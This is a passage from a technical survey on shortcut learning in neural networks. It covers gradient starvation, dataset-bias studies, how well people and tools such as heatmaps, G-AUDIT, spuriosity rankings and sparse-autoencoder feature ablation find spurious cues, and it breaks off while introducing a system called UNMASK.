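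*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens with two features of unequal strength in very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. They also showed it in a small experiment with points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and a different optimizer did not bring the curve back.

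They compare the situation to a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so it gets no further training signal for learning chess, even though the book still contains that information. To test whether a network could learn more of this information, Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, one of the four losses that Puli and colleagues later tried on Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy with reversed colours from 23.7% to 68.4%, although they tuned it on the test data. The network still retained what it had learned about colour, since its accuracy on coloured images with no digit was 9.4%, the same as for ERM. But it had also learned the shapes and was less confident about the colours.

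### A proof for a nonlinear network

The mathematical results above mostly cover linear models or networks that behave like them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses an ordinary two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, the exclusive or (XOR) rule, and neither number is informative alone. The third number is a cue that disagrees with the label in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

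In the proof, the cue weight of each neuron takes the sign that makes it useful for prediction during a very short first phase of training. It then grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar rate, but they get a much smaller head start because the early gradient pushes directly towards the cue and hardly at all towards XOR. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the cue. Large margins on the cue-consistent examples then suppress the gradient for XOR. After roughly as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue, its accuracy approaches 100% on cue-consistent examples and 0% on counterexamples as $d$ grows.

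The main restriction is that $\lambda$ must shrink towards zero faster than $1/\log d$, so counterexamples must become ever rarer as the inputs get longer. The proof also assumes a wide network, small initial weights and large batches of fresh data. For a fixed share of counterexamples, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and a simplified analysis of one neuron. In the simulations, if the share was large enough, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both kinds of example correctly. It also kept the cue in a separate set of neurons, which helps explain why retraining only the last layer can work. In the single-neuron analysis, XOR eventually overtakes the cue, but its weight grows about four times more slowly with 1% counterexamples than with 10%.

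### When a stronger correlation helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where a weaker correlation made the core feature harder to learn, contrary to what all these results suggest. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if, at any checkpoint, the model correctly classified all 2,048 test lists on which the cue gave the wrong answer.

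| Share of cue-consistent training examples | Successful runs, one layer and one attention head | Successful runs, two layers and two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 0.70 | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 0.90 | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Chou and Hoang attribute the improvement in the larger model to shortcut saturation. The model quickly learns the cue, and the gradients from the cue-consistent examples fade. The counterexamples then supply most of the remaining gradient. By the end of training at a share of 0.90, the gradient from counterexamples was on average 17 times as large as that from cue-consistent examples. Gradient starvation involves the same fading, so the outcome must also depend on what the model learns from the counterexamples. Puli and colleagues' linear model memorized the noise in the counterexamples, while most of the two-layer transformers learned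 the rule for the sum.

At a share of 0.50, the cue does not predict the label, and the larger model failed to learn the difficult rule but did not develop a strong shortcut. The result therefore does not show that balanced data makes a model rely on a cue. The cue may have helped at 0.90 because it is related to the rule. A model that can recognize whether one number is odd has part of what it needs for the sum, whereas recognizing a lake is not part of recognizing a duck.

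The effect also depends on the task. With numbers from 0 to 10, the larger model succeeded in all ten runs even at 0.50. When the label and the cue were remainders after division by three, one-layer models sometimes did better than two-layer ones. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 15 of 21 successful runs later fell back to near-shortcut performance. Chou and Hoang did not test any debiasing method, and their evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

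### Consequences for cleaning and debiasing

For data cleaning, it follows that weakening a correlation need not end a model's reliance on it. In a linear toy problem, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds that training favours the cue when

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the cue and the core feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. If the cue is twice as strong, the threshold is $\alpha = 0.75$. An editor who reduced the agreement from 95% to 80% would have done a lot of work and still left the cue with the advantage. Shrinking the cue itself, for instance by blurring the background, would lower $\beta_s$ instead. Partial cleaning can still help, as *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured lower availability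 for a cue when its correlation with the label was weaker.

Collecting more data can help if it includes counterexamples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, counting both the model and its errors. A complex core feature costs more bits to describe than a simple cue but saves bits on each example that the cue predicts badly. It becomes worthwhile when the number of examples $N$ satisfies

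$$N > \frac{\text{extra bits to describe the core feature}}{\text{bits saved per example}}$$

If the cue is always right in training, learning the real feature does not improve the model's predictions there, so no amount of data is enough to make the model learn it. Very large datasets can also make complicated cues that are specific to one source of data useful enough to learn. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched features in the order that this account predicts.

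Training-time debiasing has a similar limit. Puli and colleagues note that giving counterexamples more weight does not change the max-margin solution, because that solution depends on which examples are present, not on their weights. Discarding cue-consistent examples does change it, but leaves less data and increases the risk of overfitting. Weights still matter before training gets close to the max-margin solution, as the duplicated images showed. This may be why group DRO needed strong regularization to work well on Waterbirds.

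Training settings can also change the results on the same data. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos where the task is to recognize blond hair and gender is the shortcut, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under ERM varied by more than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and weight decay. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimizer that learns features at more even rates, on digit images with a spurious pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but SGD did better when it was faint, because SGD's bias towards the dominant feature then favoured the digit.

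## Whether people can see the cues

Data cleaning and group DRO both require somebody to notice the cue first. Whether people notice a cue depends on what it looks like and on what they already know. It helps to distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of cue | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and suspected | A chest drain, once a radiologist has named it as a possible cue | Somebody who can recognize it |
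| Visible but unsuspected | A hospital's tag that appears on the X-rays of only one age group | Somebody who thinks to ask about it |
| Countable: visible in each example, but suspicious only in the totals | The word "nobody" in SNLI | Counts over thousands of examples |
| Imperceptible | Traces of a camera or of image compression | Measurement, or records of where each image came from |

A cue can move from one row of the table to another because its kind depends on the observer as well as the cue itself. For example, the chest drain was an unsuspected cue until a radiologist reviewed a model's errors.

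### Visible cues that somebody suspects

After Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had described the problem with chest drains, finding more drains took little expertise. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) had two data science students with no experience of medical imaging label them. The students learned what drains look like from two medical articles, then independently labelled scans from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,314 chest X-rays. They discussed the scans on which they disagreed, discarded those they could not agree on, and continued until they had 300 scans of collapsed lungs with drains.

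These labels were good enough to reproduce the radiologist's finding. Models trained on 24,000 CheXpert scans had an AUC of 0.85 when all the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains and 0.77 when none did. On a second collection, for which a radiologist had labelled the drains, the same models scored 0.81 and 0.66. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues do not report how often the students agreed. Discarding the disputed scans probably left the drains that were easiest to see.

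They also describe this kind of labelling as slow, subjective and limited by what the labeller knows. The students looked for drains because an expert had told the field about them, and they would not have labelled a cue that nobody had mentioned.

### Visible cues that nobody suspects

People can overlook a cue that is visible in every example. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* reports three online experiments, with 769 participants in total, on whether laypeople notice unrepresentative training data. Participants saw a prototype of a system that recognizes emotions in faces. According to Penn State's summary of the study, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, every happy face in the biased training data was white and every unhappy face was Black, and participants failed to notice. They relied instead on the system's performance, perceiving bias when it worked worse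 for one race than for another. The participants were acting as users, however, and someone whose job is to check a dataset might look harder.

Explanation tools, which show what a trained model responds to, might help by drawing attention to a cue that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three types:

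- Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affect the model's output. The participants saw heatmaps from a method called SmoothGrad.
- Concept activation measures how strongly the model's score for a class responds to a concept, such as a hospital tag. The user has to choose the concept and supply images that contain it.
- Training point ranking lists the training images that had the most influence on a prediction.

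The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned them to two groups and told only one group explicitly about possible spurious cues. Participants then judged models that classify dog breeds. Some of the models were sound, and others relied on a planted cue. The study as a whole used three cues: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Participants saw either one type of explanation or, as a control, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

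| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Cue-reliant model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Concept activation was the only type of explanation that led participants to reject the cue-reliant models, and it did so only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues limit that success to visible cues. Heatmaps and concept activation did lower the median rating from 4 to 3 even for participants without a warning, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so a typical participant still had no clear objection to a faulty model. The warning did not help on its own, since participants who had it but saw only predictions rated the faulty models higher than the sound ones.

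Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by computer, using the dog images and X-rays of hands and knees. For one model, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of all children in one age group. They classed a model as cue-reliant if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the matching class. They scored each heatmap on its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the cue, with 1 meaning identical.

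On the hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal heatmap for the tag, but only between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur. Heatmaps can therefore confirm that a model uses a tag if the user picks an image containing it. But the heatmaps also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal for sound models that ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it.

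Concept activation had fewer false alarms, but it revealed the tag only when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it specifically. When they tested only legitimate medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not statistically distinguish the cue-reliant model from the sound one. Training point ranking has the same limitation, because the user has to start from an image that contains the cue and then notice that the top-ranked training images contain it too. All three tools are more useful for checking a cue the user already suspects than for finding a new one.

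A heatmap can also mislead when the cue lies in the same place as the core feature. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers covered different parts of medical images. The models' performance on glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no sign of a shortcut. The heatmaps could highlight the correct part of the eye even if the model was using the wrong feature there, and a doctor who saw this would probably be reassured.

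Expertise may help people see cues when these tools do not. In a conference abstract, *Dataset Examination by Radiologists Reduces Learning Shortcut Bias by AI*, Sarkar, Bajwa and Saraon (2024) retrained networks on the public datasets from 2020 studies that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and used heatmaps to look for shortcuts. Some networks relied on features outside the lungs, such as the markers that show left and right, or signs of bone development that vary with age. Performance fell when the researchers masked everything except the lungs. Radiologists and data scientists then separately reviewed samples from the affected datasets for possible cues.

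The radiologists identified cues at a higher rate (p = 0.039). The abstract omits the number of participants, the number of images they reviewed and the two rates, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Sarkar and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. The comparison covered only datasets in which heatmaps had already pointed to a cue, so it cannot show how many cues the heatmaps and both groups missed.

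The two studies are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues asked people with mixed backgrounds to judge models, whereas Sarkar and colleagues asked both groups to look for confounding cues in the images themselves. Everyone in the second study therefore had a general warning, and the remaining difference between the groups was medical knowledge. This knowledge plausibly matters most for thinking of a cue in the first place. A radiologist knows what bones look like at different ages and would find it odd if the sick patients were adults and the healthy ones children. Once an expert has named the cue, people like the two students can label it at lower cost.

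### Cues that only counting reveals

An annotator who checks SNLI pairs one at a time is unlikely to notice the link between "nobody" and contradiction. Roughly one training pair in 230 contains the word, so someone reading a thousand pairs can expect to see it about four times, and the pattern would hardly stand out even if all four were contradictions.

Most cues are weaker than "nobody" and need larger samples. Suppose that a word appears in 1% of NLI examples and that half of these are contradictions, compared with a third of all examples. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously when it reaches two standard errors, which happens after $n$ occurrences of the word, where

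$$2\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}}{n}} = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{3}, \qquad n = 32$$

If the word appears once per hundred examples, the annotator would have to read about 3,200 examples while keeping an exact tally for that word. An annotator who did not know which word to track would need a tally for every word, and more data, because some of the thousands of words will look suspicious by chance. A program can easily do this counting, either on a finished dataset or while crowdworkers are still writing it.

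The main evidence on how people handle such patterns comes from images. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) revived a game called "Name That Dataset", in which the player sees a single picture and guesses which dataset it came from. The paper used three very large collections: YFCC, which has photos from the website Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which have captioned images from across the web. This matters for shortcut learning because people who build datasets often combine sources, and a model that recognizes the source may use it to predict the label, as the pneumonia model did with hospitals.

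Twenty machine-learning researchers played the game, 14 of them with research experience in computer vision. Each classified 100 images with no time limit and could browse the labelled training images freely. Their mean accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and only two scored above 50%. The computer vision researchers did no better than the others. A standard image network, trained on a million images from each collection, scored 84.7% on new images.

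The participants knew that the collections differed, but could not find the cues. Of the nine computer vision researchers who also estimated how well a network would do, seven said 80% or 90%. When Liu and He asked which patterns the participants had used, six named people as a sign of YFCC, and three named white backgrounds as a sign of DataComp. The white backgrounds probably helped, but people appear in all three collections, so a picture of a person is useful only to somebody who knows how often each collection contains them.

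A network can't reliably tell which dataset a new image came from unless the datasets differ. Liu and He drew three artificial "datasets" at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to distinguish them. When the training set was small enough, the network memorized it perfectly, but it scored about 33%, or chance level, on new images.

Liu and He also tried to rule out technical traces that people cannot see. They added noise to all the images, blurred them, changed their colours or reduced their resolution, then retrained the network. It still scored 78.1% with strong blur and 68.4% on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces, and that at least some of what it had learned related to what the images show.

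Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this conclusion. They point out that one of Liu and He's networks scored 72.4% with only 7,000 parameters, which is very few for a network to understand pictures better than researchers do. They also found that original image sizes differ between collections. Training normally begins by resizing every image to the same dimensions. Calculating the new pixel values from the old ones leaves slight traces of the original size, which survive blur and noise. Networks could even identify the collection from computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content.

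To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a pretrained image model whose training encourages it to represent an image similarly after cropping, resizing or recolouring. They grouped the images by the similarity of these representations, without using the dataset labels, and found that the groups matched the datasets at a level close to chance.

This is good evidence that the network's 84.7% accuracy overstates the differences in content, but it does not rule them out. Grouping by similarity picks out the largest differences between images, such as those between animals and buildings, so it can miss a small but consistent difference between collections. DINOv2 may also discard differences in framing or colour that a person would see. Liu and He's participants did beat chance, although a few mentioned high or low resolution as a clue, which fits Saleknia and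 Sabokrou's account.

Part of the gap of 39 percentage points between people and the network therefore comes from traces that nobody could have seen in the resized images, rather than from the network's better counting. Saleknia and Sabokrou consider the game almost trivial when the images keep their relative sizes. Resizing hid the cue from people but left it available to the network, which is a good reason to inspect the original files as well as the processed images.

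### Cues that nobody can see

Resizing is one of several kinds of processing that leave traces in an image. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They processed ordinary photos in slightly different ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from those numbers. With the best encoders, the classifier was more than 80% accurate at distinguishing six levels of JPEG compression, where guessing would give about 17%. It did similarly well at identifying how much an image had been sharpened or resized.

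Cameras also leave traces in the photos they take. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photos with their Exif data, the technical record a camera stores with each picture. They covered 95% of each photo so that the classifier could not infer the camera from the subject. With every encoder in the same family as CLIP, the classifier still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some encoders it did so more than 30% of the time. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

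These traces can override what the picture shows. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then gave encoders one photo from a pair and tested whether they could find the other among a set of pictures. Some encoders succeeded almost every time when the rest of the set came from the other type of camera. When the rest came from the same type of camera as the query photo, the success rate of one of these encoders dropped below 85%. In its errors, it rated a picture of something else, taken with a similar camera, as a closer match than a nearly identical picture taken with a different one.

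CLIP and its relatives were the most sensitive, while encoders that learn from images without captions or labels were generally the least. Ramos and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images, for example by cropping or recolouring them. A CLIP-style model they trained with strong augmentation retained less information about processing than one they trained without it. A developer can use this remedy without knowing which trace is the problem.

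Medical images contain information that doctors do not expect. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. It was as high as 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

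The researchers tested the obvious explanations for how the networks predicted race and found that none was sufficient. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks did not need any particular part of the image, and in most cases a ninth of it was enough. When the researchers filtered out everything except the finest detail, the networks still performed well, even though the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays.

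The claim that people cannot guess patients' race from the images rests on a widespread belief among radiologists and on Gichoya and colleagues' own experience with the filtered images. They do not report a formal test in which radiologists try. Their study shows that the images contain information about race, so race could become a spurious cue if it predicted the diagnosis in the training data. The study does not show that a model trained to diagnose disease relies on race.

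It is also unclear whether the networks detect race itself or a mixture of other things that vary with it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar experiment on echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). The models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. The experiments suggest that the models relied on known confounders to predict race, meaning other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups in large datasets. The X-ray models did generalize across hospitals, so the same explanation may not apply to them. However, when Gichoya and colleagues trained on data with equal rates of disease, the AUC was only 0.75, which points toward confounders, although balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from.

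Annotators cannot erase a cue that no one can locate. Reducing the resolution, adding noise, filtering and masking all failed to remove the information about race, and Gichoya and colleagues doubt that such technical fixes will succeed. They recommend recording patients' self-reported race in medical datasets where possible, so that developers can check how well a model works for each group. Exif data could let developers do the same check for each camera, but Ramos and colleagues note that most image datasets leave it out.

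Such records can supply group labels for a cue that nobody can see in the image. A developer can use these labels to measure worst-group accuracy or train with group DRO. But someone has to suspect, early enough to keep the record, that the camera or the patient's race might matter. Some cues, such as the hidden signals that can occur in text written by language models, leave no record.

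## Finding cues with statistics, model internals and language models

Annotators can often judge a cue that a tool points out, even if they would never have noticed it themselves. Some tools compute statistics on the data, others search a trained model's internals, and recent ones use a language model to suggest patterns. They differ in which cues they can propose and how much judgement they leave to a person.

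### Statistics on the data

One of the simplest checks is a partial-input baseline. A researcher trains a model without part of the input that the task requires, then compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. The best-known examples are the hypothesis-only classifiers that beat guessing on SNLI.

The partial-input test misses cues that depend on both parts of the input, such as word overlap. A high score shows that the part given to the model contains cues, but it does not identify them or show that a model given the whole input relies on them. Ravuru and Srivastava cite a 2022 paper by Srikanth and Rudinger titled *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

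To identify individual cues, Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI separately. Let $n$ be the number of times a word occurs, $\hat{p}$ the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ the share to expect if the word carried no information, which is 1/3 for three balanced labels. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, so $z$ is the number of standard errors between the observed share and the expected one. To allow for chance findings among SNLI's roughly 28,000 different words, Gardner and colleagues divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, so $z$ has to reach about 5. A word with half its occurrences in contradictions would need about 200 occurrences to reach that threshold.

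Earlier studies, including that of Gururangan and colleagues, ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is $\log\big(\hat{p}(y \mid x_i)/\hat{p}(y)\big)$. Because the labels in SNLI are balanced, the denominator is the same for every word, and the ranking depends only on the share $\hat{p}(y \mid x_i)$. A word that occurs once gets the highest possible score, so researchers had to add an arbitrary minimum count. The two measures can rank the same words in opposite orders, as two invented words and "nobody" illustrate:

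| Word | Occurrences | Share with one label | PMI | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rare word | 10 | 90% | 0.99 | 3.8 |
| "nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5% | 1.09 | 68 |
| Invented common word | 40,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 11.3 |

PMI ranks the rare word far above the common one, even though nine cases out of ten are weak evidence after 28,000 tests. The common word has only a slight skew, but over 40,000 occurrences that skew would almost never arise by chance. In SNLI, the words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label were "for" and "to", probably because crowdworkers often added a purpose to make a sentence uncertain. For entailment, "there" had the highest $z$ and "near" the fifth highest.

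Gardner and colleagues tested whether models respond to such words by giving a model trained on SNLI a single word as either the premise or the hypothesis and leaving the other sentence empty. On average, the model gave the associated label a higher probability for words with a large $z$ than for words with a small $z$. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For another model, trained on an older entailment dataset, it was only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unlike the training data, so the effect on normal sentences may differ.

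The test measures how certain we can be that a skew exists, not how much it matters, so in a large enough dataset even a tiny skew will be statistically significant. This is enough for Gardner and colleagues, who regard any single-word correlation as spurious. Under a narrower definition, the test only produces a list of candidates, some of which, like "amazing" in film reviews, are legitimate evidence for the label.

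### Recorded attributes in medical data

Images have no obvious equivalent of words, but medical images often come with records about the patient and the scan. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that checks whether attributes in such records could become shortcuts. The paper reports tests on three kinds of data. News outlets covered the tool in August 2026.

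G-AUDIT scores each attribute in two ways. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image or text. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both utility and detectability are high, because a model cannot use information that its input does not contain.

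If a skin cancer is more common in older patients, a network could predict a patient's age from the cancer, so age would seem detectable even if the image held no other sign of it. When the disease affects the image in this way, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate attribute predictor for each label.

They applied the audit to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with the task of telling malignant from benign lesions. They excluded images with missing attributes. The scores have been adjusted for chance, and 1 means a perfect match:

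| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. The networks could detect it even though all their input images had the same resolution, which fits Saleknia and Sabokrou's finding that resizing leaves traces. The utilities look small, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage by adding an artificial mark that matched the label about as often as these attributes do. When they reversed the relation between mark and label in the test set, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was fully detectable and the relation was completely reversed.

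The audit can also flag an attribute that people would not check first. In a collection of doctors' notes labelled for stigmatizing language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. But specialty overlapped with both, since all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatrics patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore still treat patients differently by race or sex.

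Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would automatically detect cues such as chest drains, which researchers had found by hand, but it can do so only if somebody has recorded which scans contain a drain. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions rulers in photos from a cancer clinic and pen marks that doctors make on the skin. If a dataset has no column for rulers, the audit cannot test for them, although the image size might indirectly reveal the clinic. If an attribute is recorded, the cue does not have to be visible to people. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, reliably identified nearly imperceptible artifacts in tests with hundreds of trained models.

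### Features inside image models

A model learns useful patterns from its training data, so its internal features can suggest cues that nobody recorded. The explanation tools that Adebayo and colleagues tested required the user to choose a revealing image or concept. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead started from the model's features and had people interpret them.

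One study used a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the features of such networks are easier to interpret. For each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a program selected the five features that contributed most to the class score. People viewed the five images that activated each feature most strongly, along with heatmaps and altered versions that exaggerated whatever the feature detected, and marked the feature as core or spurious for that class. The label depends on the class, so a feature that responds to flowers is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

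Of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature, people marked 630 as spurious, spread over 357 classes. Examples include rippling water for otters and human hands for rhinoceros beetles. Moayeri and colleagues then scored each image $x$ of a class $c$ by how strongly it activated the class's spurious features $\mathcal{S}(c)$:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

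Here $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation within class $c$. The lowest-ranked images, such as otters on land, lack the usual cue. A few judgements per class are therefore enough to sort a million images into approximate groups.

The method recovered the background cue in Waterbirds, and the lowest-ranked waterbirds were on land. In CelebA, it also found features linked to skin colour. A model could therefore fail on people with brown skin and blond hair, a group the standard gender labels do not identify.

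Moayeri and colleagues compared 89 models on images from the top and bottom of the rankings. All the models did worse overall on images without the cues, and the same classes tended to lose accuracy in every model. The team concludes that the training data influence these failures far more than the training method does. In a few classes, accuracy was lower when the cue was present, because the cue was more strongly associated with another class.

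*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to help people spot cues in images. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (10 or 32 in this paper) and reconstructs the image from them. Ideally, each number controls one property, such as brightness or position. A program picks the numbers that differ most between classes. It then varies one of them while holding the others fixed, and a person looks at what changes in the reconstruction.

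In each of six datasets, a number representing the cue was among the top three on both of Müller and colleagues' rankings. One cue was new. In a collection of lemon photos, the bad lemons appeared in close-up and the good ones from further away. In CelebA, the autoencoder revealed the gender cue, which was not obvious from heatmaps that highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes. Most of the cues were already known, though, and people recognize a cue more easily when they expect it. The method also depends on the reconstruction, so a person could not recognize a camera trace that is invisible in the image.

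### Switching off features in a language model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used people's judgements to change the model directly. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, so a person can rarely say what one of them does. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity $\mathbf{x}$ in part of the model as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time:

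$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its strength, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the part that the dictionary fails to capture. The procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. A program estimates how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were zero, and keeps the features with large effects.
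2. A person looks at the texts that activate each of these features, and at the words it makes more likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, the researcher trains the classifier further on the same data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short professional biographies, with the task of telling professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels gave no information about which of the two differences mattered. Reweighting cannot help with such data, as Roder and Schweighofer's experiment with Waterbirds showed. The first step of SHIFT found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

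| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Agreement of 50% with gender would mean the classifier's answers were unrelated to it. The human judgements were about as useful as gender labels. When Marks and colleagues instead used gender labels to choose the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender, overall accuracy was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%.

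The test was easy, however. The researchers had built the dataset and knew that gender was the cue, even though the procedure does not require this knowledge. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, reports that simply deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies works about as well. A classifier trained on the edited biographies, using an early layer of the language model, scored 93.7%, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%. With the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was 86.5%. Switching off only the 10 features closest to the input words also gave a better worst-group accuracy (72.3%) than switching off the other 45 (58.5%).

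According to the reply, the problem is the dataset rather than the method. SHIFT would be more useful for a cue that no word list can capture, such as a tendency to agree with the user, but experiments on the biographies do not test this. SHIFT also needs a good feature dictionary, because a person cannot inspect what the dictionary leaves in the error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in these experiments.

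Later work automated the person's role. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model filtered the features, and scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81. For *SAEBench* (2025), people and a language model checked automatically chosen features and found that they matched the intended concepts. But these methods use labels for the cue to choose features, so someone must already have identified the cue.

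The benchmark from this work is also unreliable for choosing a sparse autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the score with 500 features switched off fell as the autoencoders trained, as though training made them worse. On artificial data with known features, the score was negatively correlated with true quality when many features were switched off.

### Language models as annotators

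UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava built in 2026, uses language models for both proposing and checking cues. Each proposed cue comes with a short program that tests for it, such as whether the two sentences share more than half their words. The system works in four stages:

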